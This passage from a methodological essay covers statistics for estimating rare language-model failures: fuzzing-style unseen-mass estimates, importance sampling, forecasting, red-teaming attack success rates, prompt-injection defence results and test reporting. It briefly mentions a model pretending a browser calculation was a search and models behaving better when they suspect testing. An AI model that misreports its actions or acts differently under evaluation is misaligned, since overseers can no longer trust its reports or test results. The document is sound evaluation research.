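*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies both estimates to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. The paper compares the inputs to animals that an ecologist catches, and the paths they take through the code to species. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL ran 63.6 million inputs through an image-processing library in 12 hours. No input caused a crash. The inputs took 4,944 different paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, and Chao1 implied that AFL had found 77.6% of the paths it could reach. After 24 hours the figures were 0.8 in a million and 97.9%.

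Böhme uses the first number as an upper limit on the risk that the next input causes a crash. No input has crashed the program yet, so a crash would count as a new species. A developer could apply the same reasoning to a language model by sorting all its replies, including the good ones, into kinds. But a model that has handled one kind of request well thousands of times can still fail on it occasionally, and the developer can't predict those failures from the number of other kinds seen once.

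A fuzzer's chance of triggering a bug is a poor guide to how many people will encounter it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same $s/n$ to reports from people who try out software before its release. If these testers use the software as later users will, the estimate applies to those users. It also weights each defect by how many people it affects. A count of remaining defects would not show that ten in an obscure menu may matter less than one on the sign-in screen.

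They checked the estimate in a simulation with 20 equally common defects, where they could calculate the true unseen mass.

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples where the estimate was at least the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

The estimate is slightly too high on average, as the theory predicts, but with 25 reports it was high enough in only 53% of samples. A developer who relied on it as a limit would be wrong almost half the time, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound. Chang and colleagues' approximation puts a limit that holds 95% of the time at about 56% in a typical sample, rather than 29%.

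The 89% in the third row is less reassuring than it looks, because the estimate was almost always too low when there were still defects to find. In about 89% of the samples with 100 reports, testers had found all 20 defects, so the true value was zero and no estimate could be too low. In the rest, at least one defect was missing, and each missing defect adds 5% to the true value. The estimate reaches 5% only if five defects appear exactly once, and on average only 0.6 did. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas do say that the estimate is noisy and suggest adding a margin for sampling error.

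Their simulated users each meet exactly one defect. If most real users meet none, $n$ has to include those users, or the result will again be a share of failures. The counts must also record how often people met each defect. A bug tracker that merges duplicates lists every defect once, so the estimated unseen mass would be 100%. Many red-teaming tools have the same problem because they discard near-duplicates or keep only the best test in each category. To use these estimates, a developer has to save the counts before the tool removes the repeats.

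One test can also expose several kinds of failure, like the restaurant request that can go wrong in three ways, and this complicates the estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example from fuzzing in which the hundredth input reaches a long stretch of new code. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and $s/n$ becomes 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one element seen once. Three of the 100 inputs do, so the estimate is 3%. In tests on eight real programs, the typical error of this method was a fifth of the ordinary estimate's.

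### The limits of the generator's distribution

All of these estimates describe the process that produced the tests. Böhme says his estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate, and compares the fuzzer to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh.

In the ten-mode example, nearly all of the narrow generator's 801 or so failures come from mode 1. On average, 0.8 of the other modes appear exactly once, so the estimated unseen mass is about 0.1%. That estimate is correct for this generator, because its next failure will almost certainly be another example of mode 1. But about eight of the ten modes remain unfound, and they would account for about 80% of real users' failures if users met all ten equally often.

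In about 41% of such runs, the narrow generator would expose only mode 1, and the estimate would be zero. Chao1 wouldn't help either, because its formula divides by zero when no kind of failure has been seen exactly twice.

The broad generator usually finds all ten modes, but its estimated unseen mass is about 0.7%, seven times the narrow generator's. A developer who chose the generator with the lower estimate would choose the wrong one. The estimate can show that a generator will find few new failures, but not that the target has few left. Reweighting the tests to match real usage can correct for kinds of input that the generator produces too rarely, but not for those it never produces.

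### Generators that learn as they go

The argument for $s/n$ also assumes that each failure is drawn independently from the same distribution. Developers can learn about the next failure by setting aside a random one only if the next failure comes from the same distribution as the others. A generator that learns from its results violates this assumption, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

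Suppose a search avoids every failure mode it has already found, and it finds all ten modes once each. Then $s/n$ is 100%, although no modes remain to be found. Suppose another search writes three variations of each successful test before it moves on. Each mode it finds soon has four examples, so $s/n$ is close to zero however many modes remain. Novelty rewards therefore tend to make $s/n$ too high, while methods that keep rewriting successful tests tend to make it too low.

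Fuzzers like AFL work in the second way, since they save inputs that reach new code and alter them to make more. Böhme's first study found that the estimates still worked reasonably well for them, and that the bias shrank as a campaign went on. But a later study, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), found that the standard estimates systematically and substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, because the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

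The AFL example suggests that the estimated number of missing kinds can also be wrong. After 12 hours, Chao1 implied a total of about 6,370 paths. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408, so the earlier estimate was apparently about 18% too high, even though Chao1 should err on the low side.

Some researchers have proposed waiting to make the estimate until the number of kinds seen once falls to the number seen twice, because they expect feedback to matter little by then. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this by comparing fuzzers with and without feedback, including on artificial programs in which they know how much code is reachable. They published the plan before they had results, so the rule remains unproven.

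A developer can avoid the problem by freezing the generator after training and drawing a new set of independent tests from it. The estimate then applies to the frozen generator, which may produce a narrower range of tests than it did earlier in training. The target must also stay the same. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas treat each estimate as applying only to the current version of the software, so a developer who retrains the target has to start counting again.

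### When the tests find no failures

If no test fails, or no kind of failure appears exactly once, $s/n$ is zero. That is a poor summary of the evidence, because a small risk could easily have produced the same result. Suppose each test fails with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest $p$ that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

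$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. In a service with a million conversations a day, that still allows 3,000 failures daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

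The same reasoning applies to kinds of failure that testing has not found. When no kind has appeared exactly once, one of Chang and colleagues' intervals runs from zero to about $3.7/n$. The numerator is larger than 3 because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at the upper end.

The rule is valid only if the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$. Like the other estimates, the rule applies only to the distribution that produced the tests.

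### Making rare failures more common

Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests needed. The developer draws from a second distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure less weight to correct for this. If the second distribution produces a certain bad reply 1% of the time and the real model produces it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

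Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a model choose a particular next token. They used very small models with one, two or four layers. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true values by running the models on more than four billion inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

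Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token, gave the best estimates. The alternatives fitted a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and extrapolated to the rare event. They did worse, but they can give an estimate even if no search finds a triggering input. The set-up was artificial because the tokens in each input were independent and the "failure" was a single output token.

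*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses a weakness of importance sampling, which often finds no trigger for the rarest tokens and then also estimates a probability of zero. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. A one-in-a-million event, for example, might become six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance given the one before. The method works on the model's internal values, so its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes them.

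The best method depended on how heavily overestimates and underestimates were weighted. When they counted about equally, the new method beat the strongest older one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because its estimates tended to be too high. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias.

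Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to ordinary chat models. They first showed that testing one reply per request can miss harmful behavior. They gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests and sampled 10,000 replies to each request. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

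Judge errors could account for some of that increase, because even rare false alarms add up over 10,000 replies. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be wrong, and such errors would also affect their probability estimates.

To estimate the probabilities from fewer replies, the researchers sampled replies from an altered, less safe version of each model and reweighted them. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

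Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be of little use in predicting how the model responds to the same request in other words.

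### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

Two queries can both pass a single test even if one would fail once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that difference to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. They estimate each query's probability of producing the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities.

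Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)$$

rises in a straight line with $\ln n$. This means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 0.0045% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.034%. Then $-\ln Q$ has gone from 10 to 8, a factor of 0.8. The next steps are 6.4 and 5.12, so the forecast is 0.17% for the worst query in 10,000 and 0.6% for the worst in 100,000.

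Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

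The average error was a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by an average factor of 3,000 or more. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is extremely small. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies to 10,000 queries, the average error was only a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts also correctly predicted whether any query would fail more than half the time.

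The method can also help a developer choose a generator. Jones and colleagues used it to predict whether, on a fixed budget, many tests from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one would find a more failure-prone query. The predictions were right in 63% of 223 comparisons, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

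These forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues also never forecast for more than a thousand times as many queries as they tested, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries a day. Angell and colleagues also forecast accurately for unseen queries, but they divided their paraphrases at random, so nearly every request had some wordings in the test set and others in the "unseen" set, which made the problem much easier than forecasting for new requests.

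Jones and colleagues point out that deliberately searching for failures can find ones too rare to occur in practice and miss common ones by searching the wrong inputs. Forecasting avoids the first problem, but the developer has to name the behaviour in advance, and milder signs of it must already appear in the test queries. If a model misbehaves only when a message contains one particular phrase, and no test query contains that phrase, the ten highest probabilities will come from other weaknesses and the forecast will miss this one.

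## What hard and broad test sets each allow one to conclude

Long before language models existed, software engineers had to choose between hunting for failures and sampling ordinary use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, distinguish debug testing, in which testers choose inputs they expect to fail, from operational testing, in which they draw inputs at random in the same proportions as in real use. Debug testing helps developers find faults to repair, but its failure rate has no necessary connection to the failure rate in real use. Operational testing measures that rate directly but may take an enormous number of tests to reach a rare fault.

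Testing with an adversarial generator is debug testing, and testing on a random sample of real conversations is operational testing. The conclusion a developer wants to draw determines which kind of test they need and how broad it has to be.

### Bounding an adversary

A single confirmed attack shows that a model can fail, but a search that finds none is harder to interpret. According to Kaur, what that result shows depends on how much more often the search would have succeeded against an unsafe model than against a safe one.

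Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, and the developer initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of $(1-0.1)/(1-0.9) = 9$, which takes the probability from 50% to 10%. Suppose the developer instead runs 520 fixed prompts, each of which has a 0.1% chance of drawing a harmful reply from an unsafe model and a 0.05% chance from a safe one. Even if the model passes them all, the probability that it is unsafe falls only to 44%. Kaur calculates that the model would have to pass about 4,400 such prompts to bring the probability down to 10%, as the failed campaign does.

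A failed campaign is strong evidence of safety only if campaigns fail much more often against safe models than unsafe ones. If the campaign broke 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, its failure would lower the probability that the model is unsafe only to 40%. To weigh a failed campaign, the developer needs to know how often the same campaign succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. Laboratories often have such models, but almost none report this rate. The developer also has to count a campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last.

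The search also needs coverage, because an attacker can choose any class of attack the developer left out. It also has to adapt to the target. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested several defences on a small Qwen model, first with fixed attacks and then with adaptive ones, which the attacker revised after seeing the results. The highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, from a subset the researchers describe as vulnerable.

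*AutoPI*'s search is both adaptive and broad, but it gives the attacker the user's task and hundreds of attempts, which few real attackers would have. Its developers say that their success rates don't estimate real-world risk or put an upper bound on what attackers using other methods could achieve.

### Estimating failures in use

A developer who wants to know how often users will meet a failure doesn't necessarily have to draw every test from real use. With $u(x)$ as the share of real traffic, $g(x)$ as the share of the tests and $d(x)$ as the probability of failure, the failure rate in use is

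$$\sum_x u(x)\,d(x) = \sum_x g(x)\,\frac{u(x)}{g(x)}\,d(x).$$

The developer can therefore run tests drawn from $g$ and multiply each failure by $u(x)/g(x)$. This correction, called importance weighting, works only if every kind of input that users send has some chance of appearing in the tests.

Suppose real inputs fall into two groups, and the developer draws 90% of the tests from the harder one.

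| | Ordinary inputs | Hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 95% | 5% |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 20% |
| Share of tests | 10% | 90% |
| Weight | 9.5 | 0.056 |

The true failure rate is $0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.2$, or about 1.1%. The unweighted failure rate on the tests is $0.1 \times 0.001 + 0.9 \times 0.2$, or about 18%. Multiplying each group's failures by its weight gives 1.1% again.

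The weighted estimate is right on average, but it isn't very precise. In 1,000 tests, the 100 ordinary inputs will produce no failures about 90% of the time. If one of them fails, it adds almost a percentage point to the estimate. The standard error is about 0.31 points, hardly better than the 0.33 points from 1,000 inputs drawn directly from real use.

For a fixed number of tests, the estimate is most precise when each group's number of tests is proportional to its share of use multiplied by $\sqrt{d(1-d)}$, where $d$ is the group's failure rate. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives 600 ordinary inputs and 400 hard ones here, and the standard error falls to 0.16 points. A simple random sample of real use would need about 4,300 tests to match that. So the best set for estimating failures in use has a far larger share of hard inputs than real traffic does, but a far smaller share than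 a set built for difficulty.

The developer doesn't know the failure rates in advance, but active testing uses a second model to predict which inputs the target will get wrong. It samples those inputs more often, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tried this on text classification, using up to 400 labelled examples. It typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random selection. The second model could be much smaller than the target, with 7 billion parameters to the target's 70 billion.

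In one experiment, active testing did badly because the dataset contained many wrong labels. Adversarial filtering is also vulnerable to wrong labels. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing from classification to tasks in which the model writes its own answer.

Weighting corrects the balance between groups, but not an unrepresentative sample within a group. If the developer had filled the hard group with its most difficult inputs, and the model had failed on 60% of them instead of 20%, the weighted estimate would be 3.1%. Weighting also can't account for a group that the tests omit. If 2% of real inputs are of a kind the tests never include, the model could fail on all of them or none, so the true failure rate could lie anywhere in a range two percentage points wide.

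Public benchmarks represent ordinary user queries poorly. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary users.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimated the number of failures in use by running 90 prompts 100 times each and multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of requests. This estimate is accurate only if users' requests fail as often, on average, as those 90 prompts.

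### Tests built from real traffic

Real conversations already have the right mix of cases, so they need no weighting. Williams and colleagues had new OpenAI models rewrite the replies in conversations with older ones. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across three of these releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

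For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. However, they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

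Real conversations also look less like tests. When asked to tell evaluations from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, artificial prompts will make it look safer than it is.

A sample of past use can miss some kinds of use and some rare failures. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so their results apply mainly to the remaining conversations. New features can also lead people to use a model in ways that don't appear in earlier conversations. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

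For such rare failures, the researchers suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the bias. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a related method to estimate rates down to a few failures in 100,000 from 1,024 labelled outputs. Ordinary sampling with the same number of labels would usually have found no failures. The tests involved short expressions and computer code, so they don't show that the method works for conversations.

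As OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, which are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, which is better than guessing but a weak basis for choosing between models.

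### Comparing models

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that the testers have to define, although people often treat it as a property of the model. The definition specifies a distribution of goals (what attackers ask for, and how often), a criterion for success, and the conditions of the attack, including how many attempts count towards each goal. Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare.

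The number of attempts alone can greatly change the reported success rate. If an attack has a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Two testers could therefore report 2% and 64% for the same model and attack if one measures success per attempt and the other measures success within 50 attempts.

The average success rate for single attempts doesn't determine the success rate over 50 attempts. If every harmful request has a 2% chance per attempt, about 64% of requests will succeed within 50 attempts. But if two requests in 100 always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 2%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect with two Llama 2 models. At most sampling settings, about 20% of single attempts succeeded. With 49 attempts per request, more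 random settings led to higher success rates, because some requests that almost never worked at less random settings worked occasionally at these.

They found the same problem in a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method generated 392 replies to each request and counted the most promising one, while the second generated a single reply. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per reply gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

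In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model harmful requests with no attack added and sampled 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had tested 17 attack methods on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The best reached 88% and most were below 60%, although that study used a different judge. Much of an attack's apparent strength may therefore come from trying many times.

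A judge's errors can also give different scores to two models that perform equally well. Suppose both models fail half of the tests, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. If it detects 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good replies, the reported failure rate is 46%. If it detects 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its good replies, the reported failure rate is 60%. Testers therefore need to check the judge separately on each model's replies.

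Evaluators also have to check that the requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that a study had used to test whether models broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that complying with only one would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

When the testers get these things right, hard tests can distinguish models with fewer prompts. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 40% to 20% requires about 62. A broad set of easy tests may therefore be too small to distinguish two models that a small hard set can distinguish.

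A failure rate measured on hard tests applies only to those tests. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the real rate of replies that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000, but the failure rate on prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. A simulation based on ordinary traffic correctly predicted the fall. A developer who cares about typical users should therefore trust the simulation here, though the rise might still worry a developer who cares about people deliberately seeking such help.

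A fair comparison of two models needs the same tests and number of attempts for both. Neither model should have helped to select the tests, since adversarial filtering can change the ranking. An adaptive attacker will send different messages to each model, so testers should instead keep the attacker's goals and budget the same.

### Supplying cases for training

For repairs, Frankl and colleagues ask how often a program will fail after developers have fixed everything the tests found. Suppose users encounter failure mode $i$ with probability $q_i$, and each test finds it with probability $d_i$. If every repair works perfectly, the expected failure rate after $T$ tests is

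$$\sum_i q_i\,(1-d_i)^T.$$

A hard test set can have high values of $d_i$ for failures that are rare in real use and low values for common ones. Suppose a model has 50 obscure failure modes, each affecting one conversation in ten million, and one common mode affecting one in 1,000. The generator finds each obscure mode in 1% of its tests but the common one in only one test in 100,000. After 1,000 tests, the developer will almost certainly have repaired all 50 obscure modes, but the expected failure rate will have fallen only from 0.1005% to about 0.099%. A thousand conversations sampled from real use would have had a 63% chance of revealing the common mode, and the expected failure rate after repairs would be about 0.037%.

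Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", where developers keep finding and fixing problems but the program hardly improves for its users. Their model treats all failures as equally serious, but an obscure failure that could help someone make a weapon might be more important to fix than a common one.

Training a language model to fix the failures that a test set found can also affect failures that the set didn't include. *AutoPI* cites a result from He, Wang and colleagues in which training on a narrow set of attacks raised the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

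The full results are less discouraging. The researchers added attacks from a generator trained with reinforcement learning to an existing set of fixed attacks, then trained the small Qwen model on both. In another version, they also had the model reason about whether its next action served the user's task.

| | Before training | After training | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of unfamiliar fixed attacks, average | 33.3% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
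| Success of an adaptive attack | 57.5% | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| User's task completed despite an attack | 44.5% | 40.8% | 51.2% |
| User's task completed, no attack | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |

The narrow training made the model more resistant to unfamiliar attacks on average, and the rise that *AutoPI* cites was in one family of attacks. That rise could be noise. Even if all 420 attacked test cases had belonged to this family, a difference of five percentage points would have been only about 1.6 times its standard error, treating the two sets of results as independent. The experiment also didn't compare the narrow set of attacks with an equally large but more varied one, so it can't show that lack of variety caused the rise. Adding reasoning substantially lowered the attacks' success rates, which suggests that the narrow training attacks weren't the only thing limiting the model's resistance.

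He, Wang and colleagues tested variety more directly by rewarding the generator for strategies it hadn't used before. They trained a new defender after every 50 steps and measured how often a separate family of attacks succeeded against it. The success rate fell from 50% to 20% over the run with the reward and rose from 20% to 25% over the run without it. These trends support the case for variety, but the run with the reward started with a much higher success rate, and the final difference was again only five points.

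*AutoPI* doesn't train a model on the attacks it generates, so nobody knows yet how much protection their wider range of techniques would provide. Training on varied failures still makes sense, but developers should measure the benefit with attacks from a different generator rather than infer it from a coverage score.

The last row of the table shows why repairs also need to be tested on ordinary cases. Training reduced the share of tasks the model completed by 12 percentage points when nobody was attacking it, and a test set made up only of attacks would have missed this.

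### Separate sets or one mixed set

The main argument for separate sets is that they keep the meaning of each score clear. In the example with ordinary and hard inputs, reducing the hard share of the tests from 90% to 80% would lower the unweighted failure rate from 18% to 16%, and someone who saw only the overall score might think the model had improved when it hadn't changed. Separate sets also make it easier to keep training cases out of the final evaluation.

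A mixed set saves work because each checked reply can serve several purposes. The set with 600 ordinary and 400 hard inputs gave a better estimate of the failure rate in use than 1,000 inputs drawn from real traffic. It also contained enough hard inputs to compare two models on them. The developer can report results for the two groups separately and weight them to calculate the failure rate in use.

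To weight test results, the developer must know how likely each test was to enter the set. This probability is easy to determine for a random sample, but not for a search that keeps rewriting an input until the model fails. The sensible compromise is to combine results from tests drawn with known probabilities and keep the results of adaptive searches separate.

### Dividing a budget

With 10,000 tests, a developer might start with this division. The numbers are only an illustration and treat each attempt as independent.

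| Part | Tests | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Broad sweep of 100 categories, 30 attempts each | 3,000 | Has a 96% chance of finding a failure that occurs in 10% of a category's attempts |
| Deep search in 10 categories, 400 attempts each | 4,000 | Has a 98% chance of finding a failure that occurs in 1% of a category's attempts |
| Random sample of real use | 3,000 | Measures a failure rate of 1.1% to within about 0.4 percentage points |

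The sweep shows where to search more deeply, but it has a 74% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of attempts. The developer should therefore also search deeply in categories where a failure would be very serious, even if the sweep found nothing there. More of the budget should go to real conversations if the purpose is to compare two models in ordinary use, and to the deep search if the purpose is to decide whether a dangerous capability is safe to release.

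The best balance between concentration and breadth also depends on the number of tests, with larger budgets favouring breadth. Frankl and colleagues consider testers who can shift effort between failures but can't increase the total chance that a test finds one. Suppose users meet one failure ten times as often as another, and the chances of finding the two add up to 10% per test. With 22 tests or fewer, the best plan is to look only for the common failure. With 100 tests, the best split is about 6.1% for the common failure and 3.9% for the rare one, and with 1,000 tests it is nearly equal.

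The best method can change during testing. In one example, debug testing leaves the program more reliable after 400 tests, but operational testing overtakes it after about 1,300. Testers can't know when this crossover happens, because it depends on which faults remain. That is a good reason to keep some budget for each method throughout, and to move effort away from a search when it mostly finds failures the developer already knows about.

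### What to report

For each set, the developer should report where the tests came from, how it selected them and which kinds of input they leave out. The report should also give the number of tests and failures for each category, the number of attempts per goal, the rule for counting a success and the judge's error rates for each model. If the developer calculated a failure rate in use, the report should include the weights and a confidence interval.

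The conclusions a test supports depend partly on whether it counts prompts or replies. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a reply that was worse than a fixed refusal. The model had written five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one.

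Similar tests also make a sample look larger than it is. If prompts come in groups of $m$ that share a template, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, Kaur divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

A developer who runs an adaptive search should report how many separate campaigns it ran and how often the same method broke a model known to be unsafe. It should also list the categories that received few attempts. If it drew tests independently from a fixed generator, it should report the estimated probability that the next test would be of a kind not yet seen. After repairing the model, it should report results on new attacks and on ordinary tasks, and state which of the original tests it used for training.
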